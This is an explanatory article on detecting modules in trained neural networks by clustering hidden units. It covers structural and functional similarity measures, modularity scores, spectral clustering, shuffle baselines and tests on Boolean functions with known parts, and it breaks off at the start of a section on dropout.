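# Detecting modules in trained neural networks: clustering hidden units and testing the result on functions with known parts

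## Modules, sub-functions and the idea of testing on known functions

Module detection sorts the hidden units of a trained neural network into groups to find out whether each group carries out a recognizable part of the network's task. Engineers train a network by adjusting it until its answers match the right answers for a set of examples, and they do not normally assign parts of the task to particular units. The trained network may carry out each part in a separate group of units or spread every part across all the units, and its accuracy does not show which.

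In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) asked how to recover the simpler functions that make up a task from a deep network that has learned it. Their conference slides give the example of reading, where a learner starts with letters, then moves on to words and then to context. They experimented mostly with Boolean functions, which turn input bits into output bits, because it is easier to tell whether such a function has parts. Before looking for modules, they pruned each network, removing as many units and links as they could while keeping it accurate.

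The idea of understanding a system through loosely linked parts is much older. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls, good insulation between rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach almost the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms may still differ widely. The whole building becomes uniform only after several days. Once each room has settled, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how the building's temperatures will change.

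Simon thought this kind of structure makes complex systems understandable, because an observer can ignore most of the detailed interactions between parts. But he added that complex systems without such structure may exist and largely escape our understanding.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, want modules for much the same reason. Filan, Casper and colleagues noted in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) that an analyst can inspect a system's modules one at a time and combine the findings into an account of the whole. The alternative is to study each unit separately, and a large network has a great many units. Work on clustering the units of ordinary trained networks dates from about 2017 and 2018, when a group at NTT, the Japanese telecommunications company, published a series of methods. *Modular Representation of Layered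 Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) presented an early one.

### The multilayer perceptron

Most of the experiments on known functions use a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network made of layers of units. The input layer holds the numbers that describe an example, the output layer holds the answer, and one or more hidden layers lie between them. Each unit links to every unit in the next layer and to none in its own. Each link has a weight, a number that training adjusts.

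A hidden unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its link, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. Patil and colleagues used the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged:

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The width of a hidden layer is the number of units in it. The depth of a network is the number of hidden layers, though some authors also count the input and output layers.

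Training starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right ones, and an algorithm repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts so as to lower it. For Boolean functions the usual loss is cross-entropy. The network gives for each output bit a number p between 0 and 1, and if the correct bit is y, the loss for that bit is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

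This is close to zero when p is close to y and grows without limit as p approaches the wrong value. Patil and colleagues added a small penalty on large weights. Nothing else in their training objective depends on how the network divides the computation among its hidden units.

The seed is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, including the initial weights. Two runs with different seeds can both reach perfect accuracy but end with quite different weights, so a result from one run is weak evidence about another.

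### What "module" can mean

In the literature, "module" can mean a densely connected group of units, a group of units that behave alike, or a part of the task. Much of the difficulty in the field comes from switching between these meanings.

Filan and colleagues looked for groups of units with strong links inside the group and weak links to the rest of the network. This definition refers only to the weights, so a researcher can apply it without running the network on any data.

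Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, looked for units that behave similarly instead. Two units might count as similar if their activity varies together across inputs, or if changes in them affect the output in similar ways. They offered this as a workable basis for experiments, not as a definitive account of what a module is.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) define a module as the set of weights responsible for a specific function, such as solving a sub-task. The researcher has to name that function before looking for the weights. They chose weights over units because a unit can simply pass signals along, so two computations may go through the same unit while using different weights.

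A clustering method can find groups of units with dense links or similar behaviour. People hope to learn about the parts of the task, but the method does not detect these directly, and dense links are weak evidence of them. Lange and colleagues pointed to earlier experiments in which even extremely sparse connections between groups did not guarantee that the groups processed information separately. They also observed that distinct functions often need to share information, since knowing what an object is helps in finding where it is.

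Finding groups is weak evidence that a network has modules, because a clustering algorithm can also divide a network whose weights have been randomly shuffled. Filan and colleagues therefore ran the same algorithm, with the number of clusters set to twelve, on trained networks and on shuffled copies of them, and compared the quality of the divisions.

Csordás and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it remained unclear whether modules defined by connections or activity statistics correspond to a functional decomposition. Patil and colleagues said nearly the same in 2023 about the clustering work published up to then. It is therefore safer to use "module" only for a group of hidden units that a method assigns to one cluster, and to use another word for the parts of the task, such as Patil and colleagues' term "sub-functions".

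### A function with two independent halves

Take a function with four input bits, x₁ to x₄, and four output bits, y₁ to y₄. The first half adds x₁ and x₂ and writes the sum as a two-digit binary number, y₁y₂. The second half adds x₃ and x₄ in the same way and writes the sum as y₃y₄. The first test function in *Neural Sculpting* has this layout, with two outputs that depend only on one pair of inputs and two that depend only on the other; the additions are an illustration. The first half works like this:

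| x₁ | x₂ | a = x₁ AND x₂ | o = x₁ OR x₂ | y₁ = a | y₂ = o AND NOT a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A **function graph** represents such a calculation as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of nodes and arrows in which no path leads back to its start. Input nodes have no incoming arrows, and output nodes have no outgoing ones. In Patil and colleagues' version, every non-input node is a gate that computes AND, OR or the identity (which copies its input), and each arrow either passes a bit on unchanged or negates it. The first half of the example has four gates (a, o, y₁ and y₂), the second half has four more, and no arrow connects the halves.

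A **sub-function** is a part of the target function that computes a result from its own inputs. In the graph, it appears as a set of nodes linked strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. The four gates in each half form a sub-function.

Two sub-functions are **input-separable** if their incoming arrows start from non-overlapping sets of nodes. The two halves are input-separable because one uses only x₁ and x₂ and the other only x₃ and x₄.

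A sub-function is **reused** if its result feeds two or more later operations. If we treat gate a as a sub-function, it is reused because its result feeds both y₁ and y₂. Gate o feeds only y₂, so it is not reused.

Whether a is reused depends on how one draws the graph. For example, computing y₂ as (x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (x₂ AND NOT x₁) gives the same bits without using a. The independence of the halves is more robust because it is a property of the function itself, so changing x₃ never changes y₁, however the outputs are computed.

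Both halves of the example perform addition, but this is not reuse in the sense just defined. Patil and colleagues distinguish reusing a result from repeating an operation on different inputs, which an ordinary network has to learn afresh for each set of inputs. Csordás and colleagues had found this in 2020, when they trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers. The two additions shared few weights. After they removed the weights needed for the first pair, a feedforward network still added the second pair correctly about 94 per cent of the time.

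A network can compute the example exactly without keeping its two halves separate. Suppose that one hidden unit computes x₁ + x₃ and another computes x₁ + 2x₃, so that neither unit belongs to just one half. The next layer can still obtain x₃ by subtracting the first value from the second, and x₁ by doubling the first and subtracting the second. The halves also can't be identified from which units are connected. In a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 24 units each, 576 paths lead from x₃ to y₁, although y₁ does not depend on x₃. Any trace of the two halves must therefore be in the sizes of the weights or in the activity of the units.

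### The validation procedure

A function like this makes it possible to test a clustering method against a known answer. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a function with known parts and write down its function graph.
2. Train networks on the function, varying width, depth and seed. For a Boolean function the data can be the complete truth table, which has 16 rows in the example. Patil and colleagues added random noise to the rows during training and used the clean rows to check accuracy.
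3. Cluster the hidden units of each network with a method that receives the trained network but not the function graph.
4. Compare the modules with the sub-functions in the graph, and count how often they match.

The count in the last step gives the recovery rate, the share of training runs in which the detected modules match the chosen graph or a stated part of it. Patil and colleagues ran each combination of three widths, three depths and four seeds, or 36 runs, for each of their four basic Boolean functions. They counted a run as a success if the method found a module corresponding to an input-separable or reused sub-function.

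Watanabe and colleagues had followed the same steps in 2017 on a simpler problem. They generated data from three small random networks, each with 15 inputs and 15 outputs, and merged the three data sets. They trained a single network with 45 inputs, 45 hidden units and 45 outputs on the merged data, and their method split it into three independent networks. In a harder version, they added one to ten bundles of cross-links to the networks that generated the data. The method sorted the units almost correctly with up to seven bundles and began to fail at eight. They presented these results as diagrams of the recovered structure and gave no success rate over repeated runs, so the experiment shows that recovery is possible but not how reliable it is.

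*Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, a follow-up by Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), describes two limitations of the earlier clustering methods. They could show which inputs and outputs a cluster mainly connected to, but they did not measure how strongly each input affected the cluster or how much the cluster contributed to each output. The simplified picture of the network also changed greatly depending on the threshold used.

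### Why natural tasks cannot supply the check

The first step of the procedure fails for a task such as image classification, because nobody knows the function graph. People can suggest plausible parts, such as detecting wheels as a step in recognizing cars, but there is no agreed list of parts to check a set of modules against.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) studied whether groups of units in image classifiers perform sub-tasks that a person can understand. They acknowledged that answering this directly would need human judgement, which does not scale, so they measured two proxies. A group is "important" if the network performs worse without it, and "coherent" if its units respond to the same features of the input. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The groups their clustering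 found were important disproportionately often, though not always more important on average, and they were reliably more coherent, except with respect to the class label. This is fair evidence that the groups are not arbitrary, but it does not identify the sub-task that a group performs, and it cannot reveal a sub-task that the clustering missed.

Watanabe and colleagues had the same problem with statistics on 1,905 Japanese municipalities. Their method produced a readable diagram, in which one cluster of inputs, including the number of households and the number of people moving away, was used to predict births, deaths and marriages. The diagram may well be right, but they conceded that what one learns from it depends on the analyst as well as the data, and that evaluating it quantitatively would need statistical tests that did not yet exist.

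Failures to find modules are just as hard to interpret. If a method finds no clear modules in an image classifier, the task may have no separable parts, the network may have learned the parts in a mixed form, or the method may have failed to detect them. In the example with two additions, the task has separable parts, so a failure must come from the network or the method.

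## Grouping units by their connections

A structural method uses only the network's weights. Filan and colleagues first turn the trained network into a graph. Each unit, including the input and output units, becomes a node, and each non-zero weight becomes a link whose strength is the weight's absolute value. The graph omits the biases, the direction in which signals travel, and the signs of the weights. Units that have lost all their links through pruning are removed.

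They also studied convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small grids of weights, called kernels, across it. For these networks, each node represents a channel, a set of units that apply the same kernels at different positions in the image. The strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in the kernel that joins them.

### Two scores for a split

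Two scores measure how well a split keeps the strong links inside the clusters. For a cluster X, let W(X) be the total strength of the links that leave it. Let vol(X) be the total link strength of its units, so that a link inside the cluster counts twice, once at each end. The **normalized cut** of a split into k clusters is

N = W(X₁)/vol(X₁) + W(X₂)/vol(X₂) + … + W(Xₖ)/vol(Xₖ)

Lower values are better. Dividing by vol(X) discourages an algorithm from putting one weakly linked unit in its own cluster, because all of that unit's links would leave the cluster and the cluster would add 1, the maximum, to the sum.

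Filan and colleagues interpret N more intuitively. If you pick a cluster at random, then pick one of its link ends with a probability proportional to the link's strength, the chance that the link leads out of the cluster is N/k. Hod and colleagues include an extra factor of one half in the normalized cut, so their formula gives half the value for the same split.

The modularity score Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004 for networks in general, compares the links inside clusters with the number expected by chance:

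Q = (e₁ − a₁²) + (e₂ − a₂²) + … + (eₖ − aₖ²)

Here e is the share of all link strength that lies inside a cluster, and a is the share of all link ends that belong to it. If someone cut every link and rejoined the ends at random, a cluster with a share a of the ends would contain about a² of the links. Q is the excess over this chance baseline, so higher values are better.

As an example, take two layers of four units, a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄. Units a₁ and a₂ both link to b₁ and b₂, and units a₃ and a₄ both link to b₃ and b₄. One stray link joins a₂ to b₃. All nine links have strength 1. The natural split puts each block of four units in its own cluster. Each cluster then has four internal links and one that leaves, so vol(X) = 9 and

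N = 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9 ≈ 0.22

Q = (4/9 − 1/4) + (4/9 − 1/4) = 7/18 ≈ 0.39

| Links present | Split | N | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | the two blocks | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 9 | first layer against second layer | 2 | −0.5 |
| all 16 | the two blocks | 1 | 0 |

When every possible link is present, half of each cluster's links lead out of it, which is the share expected by chance. Splitting the network by layer gives the worst possible scores, because units in the same layer have no links to each other.

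If all the clusters have the same vol(X), each score can be calculated from the other for a given k, because Q = 1 − (N + 1)/k. The normalized cut rises with the number of clusters, so values of N are comparable only for the same k. For pruned networks that recognize handwritten digits, Filan and colleagues found averages of 0.33 with two clusters, 2.00 with four, 4.56 with seven and 7.14 with ten.

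### Spectral clustering

Eight units can be split into two clusters in only 127 ways, so a computer can try them all. A network with hundreds of units has too many splits for this, and no known algorithm finds the lowest normalized cut quickly in every case. Spectral clustering first solves an easier version of the problem, in which each unit gets a position on a continuous scale instead of a cluster. The method has four steps.

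1. Write the link strengths in a table A, with one row and one column per unit, and the total link strength of each unit on the diagonal of a second table D. Compute the normalized Laplacian, L = D⁻¹(D − A).
2. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per unit, that L only multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue.
3. Use each unit's entries in these k lists as its coordinates.
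4. Sort the resulting points into k clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats.

The method works because a small eigenvalue means that each unit's number is close to the average of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by link strength. Strongly linked units therefore end up near each other.

In the example, the first eigenvector gives every unit the same number, so it can't separate them. The second has an eigenvalue of about 0.14. After scaling, its entries are 1.16 for a₁, 1 for b₁ and b₂, and 0.56 for a₂ in one block, and −1.16 for b₄, −1 for a₃ and a₄, and −0.56 for b₃ in the other. The sign separates the two blocks, and the two units joined by the stray link, a₂ and b₃, have the entries closest to zero.

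The researcher has to choose k, and the algorithm always returns that many clusters.

### Grouping each layer by its incoming and outgoing links

Watanabe and colleagues at NTT instead clustered each layer separately, grouping units with similar links to the layers before and after. They did this because most clustering methods for networks assume that members of a group link to each other, and units in the same layer never do. In the example, a₁ and a₂ belong together because both link to b₁ and b₂.

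They trained their networks with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. They then counted a link as present if its absolute weight reached a threshold. The method assumes that links to and from the units of a cluster follow one common pattern. For each cluster c it estimates three sets of numbers: πc, the share of the layer's units in the cluster; τci, the chance that a link into the cluster comes from unit i in the previous layer; and τ′cj, the chance that a link out of it goes to unit j in the next layer. Starting from random values, it alternates between two calculations:

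- For each unit, it works out the probability of membership in each cluster. This is proportional to πc, multiplied by τci for every unit i that feeds the unit and by τ′cj for every unit j that the unit feeds.
- It re-estimates π, τ and τ′ from these probabilities.

Watanabe and colleagues ran 200 rounds from each of ten random starts, kept the most likely result, and assigned each unit to its most probable cluster.

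To draw a simplified picture of the network, they divided the number of links between two clusters by the number possible and kept the connections whose ratio was above a second threshold. The picture can depend heavily on this threshold. In the example, the ratio is 1 between {a₁, a₂} and {b₁, b₂}, and 0.25 between {a₁, a₂} and {b₃, b₄}. The picture shows two separate networks with a threshold of 0.3, but a connection between them with a threshold of 0.2.

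In their April 2018 follow-up, Watanabe and colleagues still clustered units by their weights, but they recorded positive and negative weights separately so that two units with opposite effects no longer counted as similar. They also described what each cluster does by replacing one input with its average value and measuring how much the cluster's activity changed, then replacing the cluster's activity with its average and measuring how much each output changed.

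Watanabe and colleagues also used Q, but they computed it on a new graph in which each link is weighted by the number of neighbours the two units share. In the example, a₁ and a₂ share two neighbours, while a₂ and a₃ share one. Splitting each layer into its own two clusters gives a Q of 0.42 on this graph, compared with 0.39 for the two blocks in the original graph. A reported Q is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the graph used to compute it.

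They then tested whether networks with a higher Q make smaller errors on new data. For data with three independent parts, they trained 300 networks in each of several settings. In the clearest case the correlation between Q and error was −0.61, so networks with cleaner divisions tended to make smaller errors. In another setting it was 0.04, and for the Japanese municipality data it was −0.03. This link seems to depend on the task having separate parts.

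### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Filan and colleagues published their comparison with shuffled networks in two versions, which differ in the number of clusters, the number of shuffles and the networks tested. The earlier version, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), covers multilayer perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 units. The networks learned to classify small greyscale images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles, shrunk and converted to greyscale). After ordinary training, a second phase pruned 90 per cent of the weights.

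They split each pruned network into four clusters. They then randomly shuffled the weights within each layer and split the shuffled network again, repeating this 320 times. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the weights, so each layer keeps the same values, including the same number of zeros. They trained half the networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step.

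| Data | Dropout | Networks with a lower N than all 320 shuffles | Average N, trained | Average N, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | no | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Dropout made networks easier to divide. This was surprising because dropout randomly removes inputs during training, which might be expected to make each unit depend on many inputs and so make the network harder to divide. Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were harder to divide than all of their own shuffles. These networks also classified poorly, with about 42 per cent accuracy, but the CIFAR-10 networks with dropout were no more accurate.

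The differences are also small. With four clusters, an N of 2.00 means that half of a typical cluster's link strength leads out of it, and an N of 1.84 means that 46 per cent does. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* describes the trained networks as "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. The result also depends on the number of clusters. With two clusters, no MNIST or Fashion-MNIST network had a lower N than all its shuffles, while nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks did, with or without dropout.

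The 2021 version, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, uses twelve clusters, 50 shuffles and mostly five networks per condition. Filan and colleagues added small convolutional networks and a larger convolutional design called VGG, which they trained on CIFAR-10. They also tried two penalties on large weights: L1, the sum of the absolute weights, and L2, the sum of their squares. The table shows how many of the five networks had a lower N than all 50 shuffles, before and after pruning.

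| Network and data | Neither | Dropout | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 3 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Fashion-MNIST | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 3 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 1 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

Multilayer perceptrons passed the test reliably with dropout or with no regularization. For MNIST without dropout, pruning lowered the average N from 10.02 to 8.88. Much of this drop occurred because any network with fewer links is easier to cut, and the average for the shuffled networks also fell, from 10.17 to 9.18. But the gap between trained and shuffled networks roughly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.30. With dropout, pruning widened the gap from 0.33 to 0.90.

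Most of the convolutional networks failed. After pruning, none of the 40 small ones beat all its shuffles, although those trained on MNIST classified about 99 per cent of digits correctly. The VGG networks passed reliably only with both pruning and dropout. After pruning, all five trained with dropout alone passed, as did four of the five trained with both dropout and L2. Before pruning, only one VGG network passed, and it was trained with both dropout and L2.

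In one odd-looking failure, pruned MNIST perceptrons trained with L1 had an average N of 10.06, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. This may be because shuffling a very sparse network leaves tiny groups of units with almost no links to the rest, which an algorithm can split off while adding very little to N. Filan and colleagues saw such splits in some of their L2 networks, where N was close to zero. They retrained those networks until N was clearly higher, so the L2 results come from a selected set.

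They also tested six published networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each had a lower N than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though sometimes by very little. ResNet-34, for example, scored 6.32, against an average of 6.38 for its shuffles.

### What a shuffle can rule out

If a network's units cluster better than those of copies with shuffled weights, this shows that its weights are not arranged at random. The arrangement may arise because a group of units computes a sub-function, but Filan and colleagues' experiments show that it can have other causes.

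The most informative experiment used images of random pixels with random labels. Networks trained on 60,000 such images could not learn them, and none of 20 pruned networks beat all its shuffles. With only 3,000 images, networks trained without dropout memorized every label, and each of the ten beat all its shuffles. Their average N was 8.75, against 9.15 for the shuffles, which is about the same gap as for Fashion-MNIST (8.69 against 9.03).

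So the clusters come from learning and are not a by-product of the training algorithm. But a network that has learned random labels can pass the test as clearly as a real image classifier, even though random labels have no sub-functions. No intermediate result helps to predict a label that is unrelated to the picture. The 2020 version found the same pattern with four clusters, although 4 of 20 networks that learned nothing in 1,000 passes over the 60,000 images also beat all their shuffles.

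Besides destroying the grouping of units, shuffling a layer of a trained network evens out any large differences in the size of the units' weights. Q's chance baseline, by contrast, keeps each unit's total link strength.

Pruning complicates matters further because it determines which links exist. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* tested this with a stricter shuffle that rearranged only the non-zero weights and left every link in place. For MNIST, seven of ten networks trained without dropout and nine of ten trained with it beat all 320 of these shuffles. For Fashion-MNIST, seven networks trained with dropout did so, but none of the ten trained without it did, although all ten had beaten the ordinary shuffles. The pattern of surviving links may account for most of the result in that last group.

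Rescaling weights can also change a network's graph without changing the function it computes. This happens if someone multiplies all the incoming weights and the bias of a ReLU unit by 10 and divides its outgoing weights by 10. Suppose the first layer in the example above receives its inputs from a layer outside the graph, and someone rescales a₂ in this way. The three links from a₂ now have a strength of 0.1, and the normalized cut for the same two blocks falls from 0.22 to 0.03. Filan and colleagues corrected for this when they trained networks to be easy to cluster, since training could otherwise lower N by rescaling alone. Their basic measure for ordinary perceptrons doesn't include this correction.

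A better test would use a task with known parts, and one experiment came close. The researchers placed two half-width digits side by side and trained perceptrons to give the last digit of their sum. A network can do this by processing each half separately and combining the results at the end. As a control, the researchers used pairs showing the same digit and trained networks to give only that digit. After pruning, all five networks trained on sums clustered better than their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.72. Three of the five control networks did so, and the average margin for the controls was 0.11. When items of clothing replaced the digits, the average margins were nearly the same (0.41 for sums and 0.35 for controls).

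A similar task for convolutional networks put the two pictures in different input channels. After pruning, no network scored better than all of its shuffled versions, even though the task had two separable parts. Failing the test, like passing it, is therefore weak evidence about whether a network has separate parts.

In a third task, networks were trained to compute the values of 512 polynomials in two variables, each a sum of terms from the same small set, such as x²y². Each term appears in half of the polynomials, so computing it once and reusing it would be efficient. Without a weight penalty, all five pruned networks scored much better than their shuffled versions (8.01 against 9.30). This fits the idea that reused terms produce clusters, but Filan and colleagues did not check whether any cluster computed a particular term.

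### Are the clusters important and coherent?

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* stated that it gave "almost no understanding" of what the clusters do. In 2021, Hod, Filan and colleagues studied this using their two proxies, importance and coherence. They used 16 clusters for most networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They divided each cluster into groups by layer, because units in early and late layers tend to represent different things. To measure a group's importance, they set the weights into and out of it to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy.

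They ranked each cluster against its 19 random counterparts and combined the ranks into one figure per network. This figure would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups, and it is higher if unusually many clusters rank near the top. A second figure compares the average cluster with the average random group, with 1 meaning no difference.

The figures for importance were 2.13 and 1.12 for perceptrons trained on MNIST and clustered by their weights, and 2.54 and 1.21 for a VGG network trained on ImageNet. For VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, they were only 1.50 and 0.68. A few clusters in the CIFAR-10 networks mattered a lot, but removing a typical one did less harm than removing random units. A researcher could use such clusters to decide where to look, but could not assume that each one has a distinct function.

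To measure coherence, they generated an image that excited all the units of a group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite the whole group, the group's units probably respond to related features. By this measure, they found the clusters more coherent than random groups. Clustering by activity instead of weights, which the next section describes, gave broadly similar results.

Duplicate units could explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Dropout tends to make a network store the same information in several units. Such copies would probably land in one cluster, respond to the same images and do damage when removed together, without carrying out an interesting part of the task. Hod and colleagues replied that clustering by activity should pick up copies more readily than clustering by weights, yet it did not give reliably better scores. They also trained VGG networks without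 dropout or L2, which should contain fewer copies, and still found important and coherent clusters on many measures. For clusters based on weights, however, the evidence is mixed. The ranking figure for importance fell from 1.50 to 1.27, while the comparison of averages rose from 0.68 to 1.03.

Hod and colleagues also returned to the task of adding two digits shown side by side, where they knew how the work could sensibly be divided. They used a technique from Watanabe's *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (2018) to picture which part of the image each cluster responds to. The technique correlates every unit's activity with every pixel, flips signs where needed so that opposite units do not cancel out, and averages the results over the cluster. Almost all the clusters in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one half of the image, and more clearly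 than random groups did. This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that clusters based on weights can match real parts of a task. However, it covers only that layer, and they presented it as pictures without a recovery rate.

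## Grouping units by what drives them and what they affect

A functional method groups units by what they do while the network processes examples, so it needs data as well as weights. In 2022, Lange and colleagues distinguished "upstream" measures of similarity, which compare what drives the units, from "downstream" measures, which compare what the units affect. When they applied both kinds to the same networks, they usually found different modules.

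### Four measures of similarity

Each measure assigns a number S(i, j) to every pair of units i and j in the same hidden layer. In the formulas, hᵢ is the activity of unit i, h̄ᵢ is its average activity, K is the number of examples, and Σₖ denotes a sum over the examples.

**Covariance** is an upstream measure. It is large if the activity of the two units rises and falls together from one example to the next:

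S(i, j) = |Σₖ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ)| / (K − 1)

The activity-based clusters of Hod and colleagues also rest on this kind of similarity.

**Input sensitivity** is upstream too, but it looks at small changes to a single example. The derivative ∂hᵢ/∂x_d is the rate at which unit i's activity changes when input d changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Two units are similar if they react to the same inputs:

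S(i, j) = |Σₖ Σ_d (∂hᵢ/∂x_d)(∂hⱼ/∂x_d)| / K

**Output sensitivity** is the downstream counterpart. It compares how much each output y_o changes when someone nudges one unit or the other:

S(i, j) = |Σₖ Σ_o (∂y_o/∂hᵢ)(∂y_o/∂hⱼ)| / K

**The Hessian of the loss** is also downstream. A Hessian is a table of second derivatives, and here each entry gives the rate at which a change in unit j alters unit i's effect on the loss L:

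S(i, j) = |Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ| / K

The idea comes from the engineer Hod Lipson, who suggested in 2007 that a part of a system is less modular if its effect on the system's function depends on elements outside it.

In a ReLU network, the Hessian measure uses the same derivatives as output sensitivity but weights them by the curvature of the loss. With cross-entropy, the weight for an output bit is p(1 − p), where p is the network's predicted probability. This weight is largest at p = 0.5 and almost zero when p is near 0 or 1, so the measure depends mainly on examples with uncertain predictions.

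Each formula uses an absolute value, so a unit that always does the opposite of another counts as similar to it. But the absolute value applies to the total over all examples, so two units that react alike to half the examples and in opposite ways to the other half can score zero.

All four measures depend on the scale of a unit's activity, and a few highly variable units could dominate the result. Lange and colleagues therefore tried each measure in a normalized form as well:

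Ŝ(i, j) = S(i, j) / √(S(i, i) S(j, j))

The normalized value lies between 0 and 1. For covariance, it is the absolute value of the ordinary correlation. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can distort a graph based on weights, but it doesn't change the normalized measures because the scaling factor cancels.

Lange and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that covariance, which keeps the scale, is more meaningful than correlation because the directions of greatest variation in activity affect learning. They kept both forms, which gave them eight measures.

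### One network, two correct groupings

A small example shows how the two kinds of measure can disagree without either being wrong. A network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has to give their sum and their difference. It has four hidden units, which only copy their inputs and have no activation function:

h₁ = x₁, h₂ = x₁, h₃ = x₂, h₄ = x₂

y₁ = h₁ + h₃, y₂ = h₂ − h₄

The table gives the normalized similarities over the four possible inputs, using squared error as the loss. Both upstream measures give the same values, and so do both downstream measures.

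| Pair | What the two units share | Upstream | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ and h₂ | input x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| h₃ and h₄ | input x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| h₁ and h₃ | output y₁ | 0 | 1 |
| h₂ and h₄ | output y₂ | 0 | 1 |
| h₁ and h₄ | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| h₂ and h₃ | nothing | 0 | 0 |

An upstream method groups the units by the input they carry, which gives the modules {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. A downstream method groups them by the output they produce, which gives {h₁, h₃} and {h₂, h₄}. Both groupings are correct, and each has a Q of 0.5 by its own measure and −0.5 by the other. A researcher looking for the part of the network that adds needs the downstream grouping, and one looking for the units that carry x₁ needs the upstream one.

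The groupings differ because both outputs depend on both inputs. In the earlier example with two separate additions, a network could have two completely separate halves. All four measures would give zero similarity to any two units from different halves, provided the data included the whole truth table. They could still group the units within a half differently.

### Searching for the best clusters

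Lange and colleagues used a table of similarities to search for the split with the highest Q, which measures how much the similarity within clusters exceeds what chance would give. They did not fix the number of clusters in advance.

As with the normalized cut, an exact search is infeasible. A layer of 64 units can be divided into two clusters in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways, and into any number of clusters in more than 10⁶⁰ ways. Finding the highest Q is also NP-complete, and most computer scientists doubt that a fast exact method exists for such problems. Lange and colleagues therefore used an approximate search in two stages.

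The first stage is spectral. It starts with all the units in one cluster and uses a table B that compares each similarity with its chance level:

B(i, j) = A(i, j) − aᵢaⱼ

Here A is the similarity table without its diagonal, scaled so that all entries add up to 1, and aᵢ is the sum of row i. The algorithm then does the following:

1. Take the part of B that covers one cluster and find its leading eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.
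2. Put the units with positive entries in one new cluster and those with negative entries in another.
3. Keep the split if it raises Q, and try to divide each new cluster in the same way. Otherwise leave the cluster whole.
4. Stop when no cluster is left to try.

In the four-unit example with upstream similarities, the leading eigenvector is (1, 1, −1, −1), so the first split separates h₁ and h₂ from h₃ and h₄. Within the pair h₁ and h₂, both entries of the next eigenvector have the same sign, so the algorithm does not split the pair further.

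An early split can put a unit in the wrong cluster, so the second stage revises the result by Monte Carlo reassignment. The algorithm picks a unit at random and computes the Q that would result from moving it to each existing cluster or to a new one. It then picks one of these moves at random, strongly favoring those with a higher Q. Occasionally it picks a move that lowers Q, which can help it escape from a clustering that no single move would improve. It keeps the best clustering found during the search.

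Both stages were useful. Reassignment often improved on the spectral result. On a sample of 5 per cent of the similarity tables, the full procedure did at least as well as 1,000 reassignment steps that started with all units in one cluster.

Using the score means assuming that the chance baseline Newman and Girvan designed for links between nodes also suits similarities between units. Lange and colleagues acknowledged that this isn't obvious.

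### Dropout and near-copies

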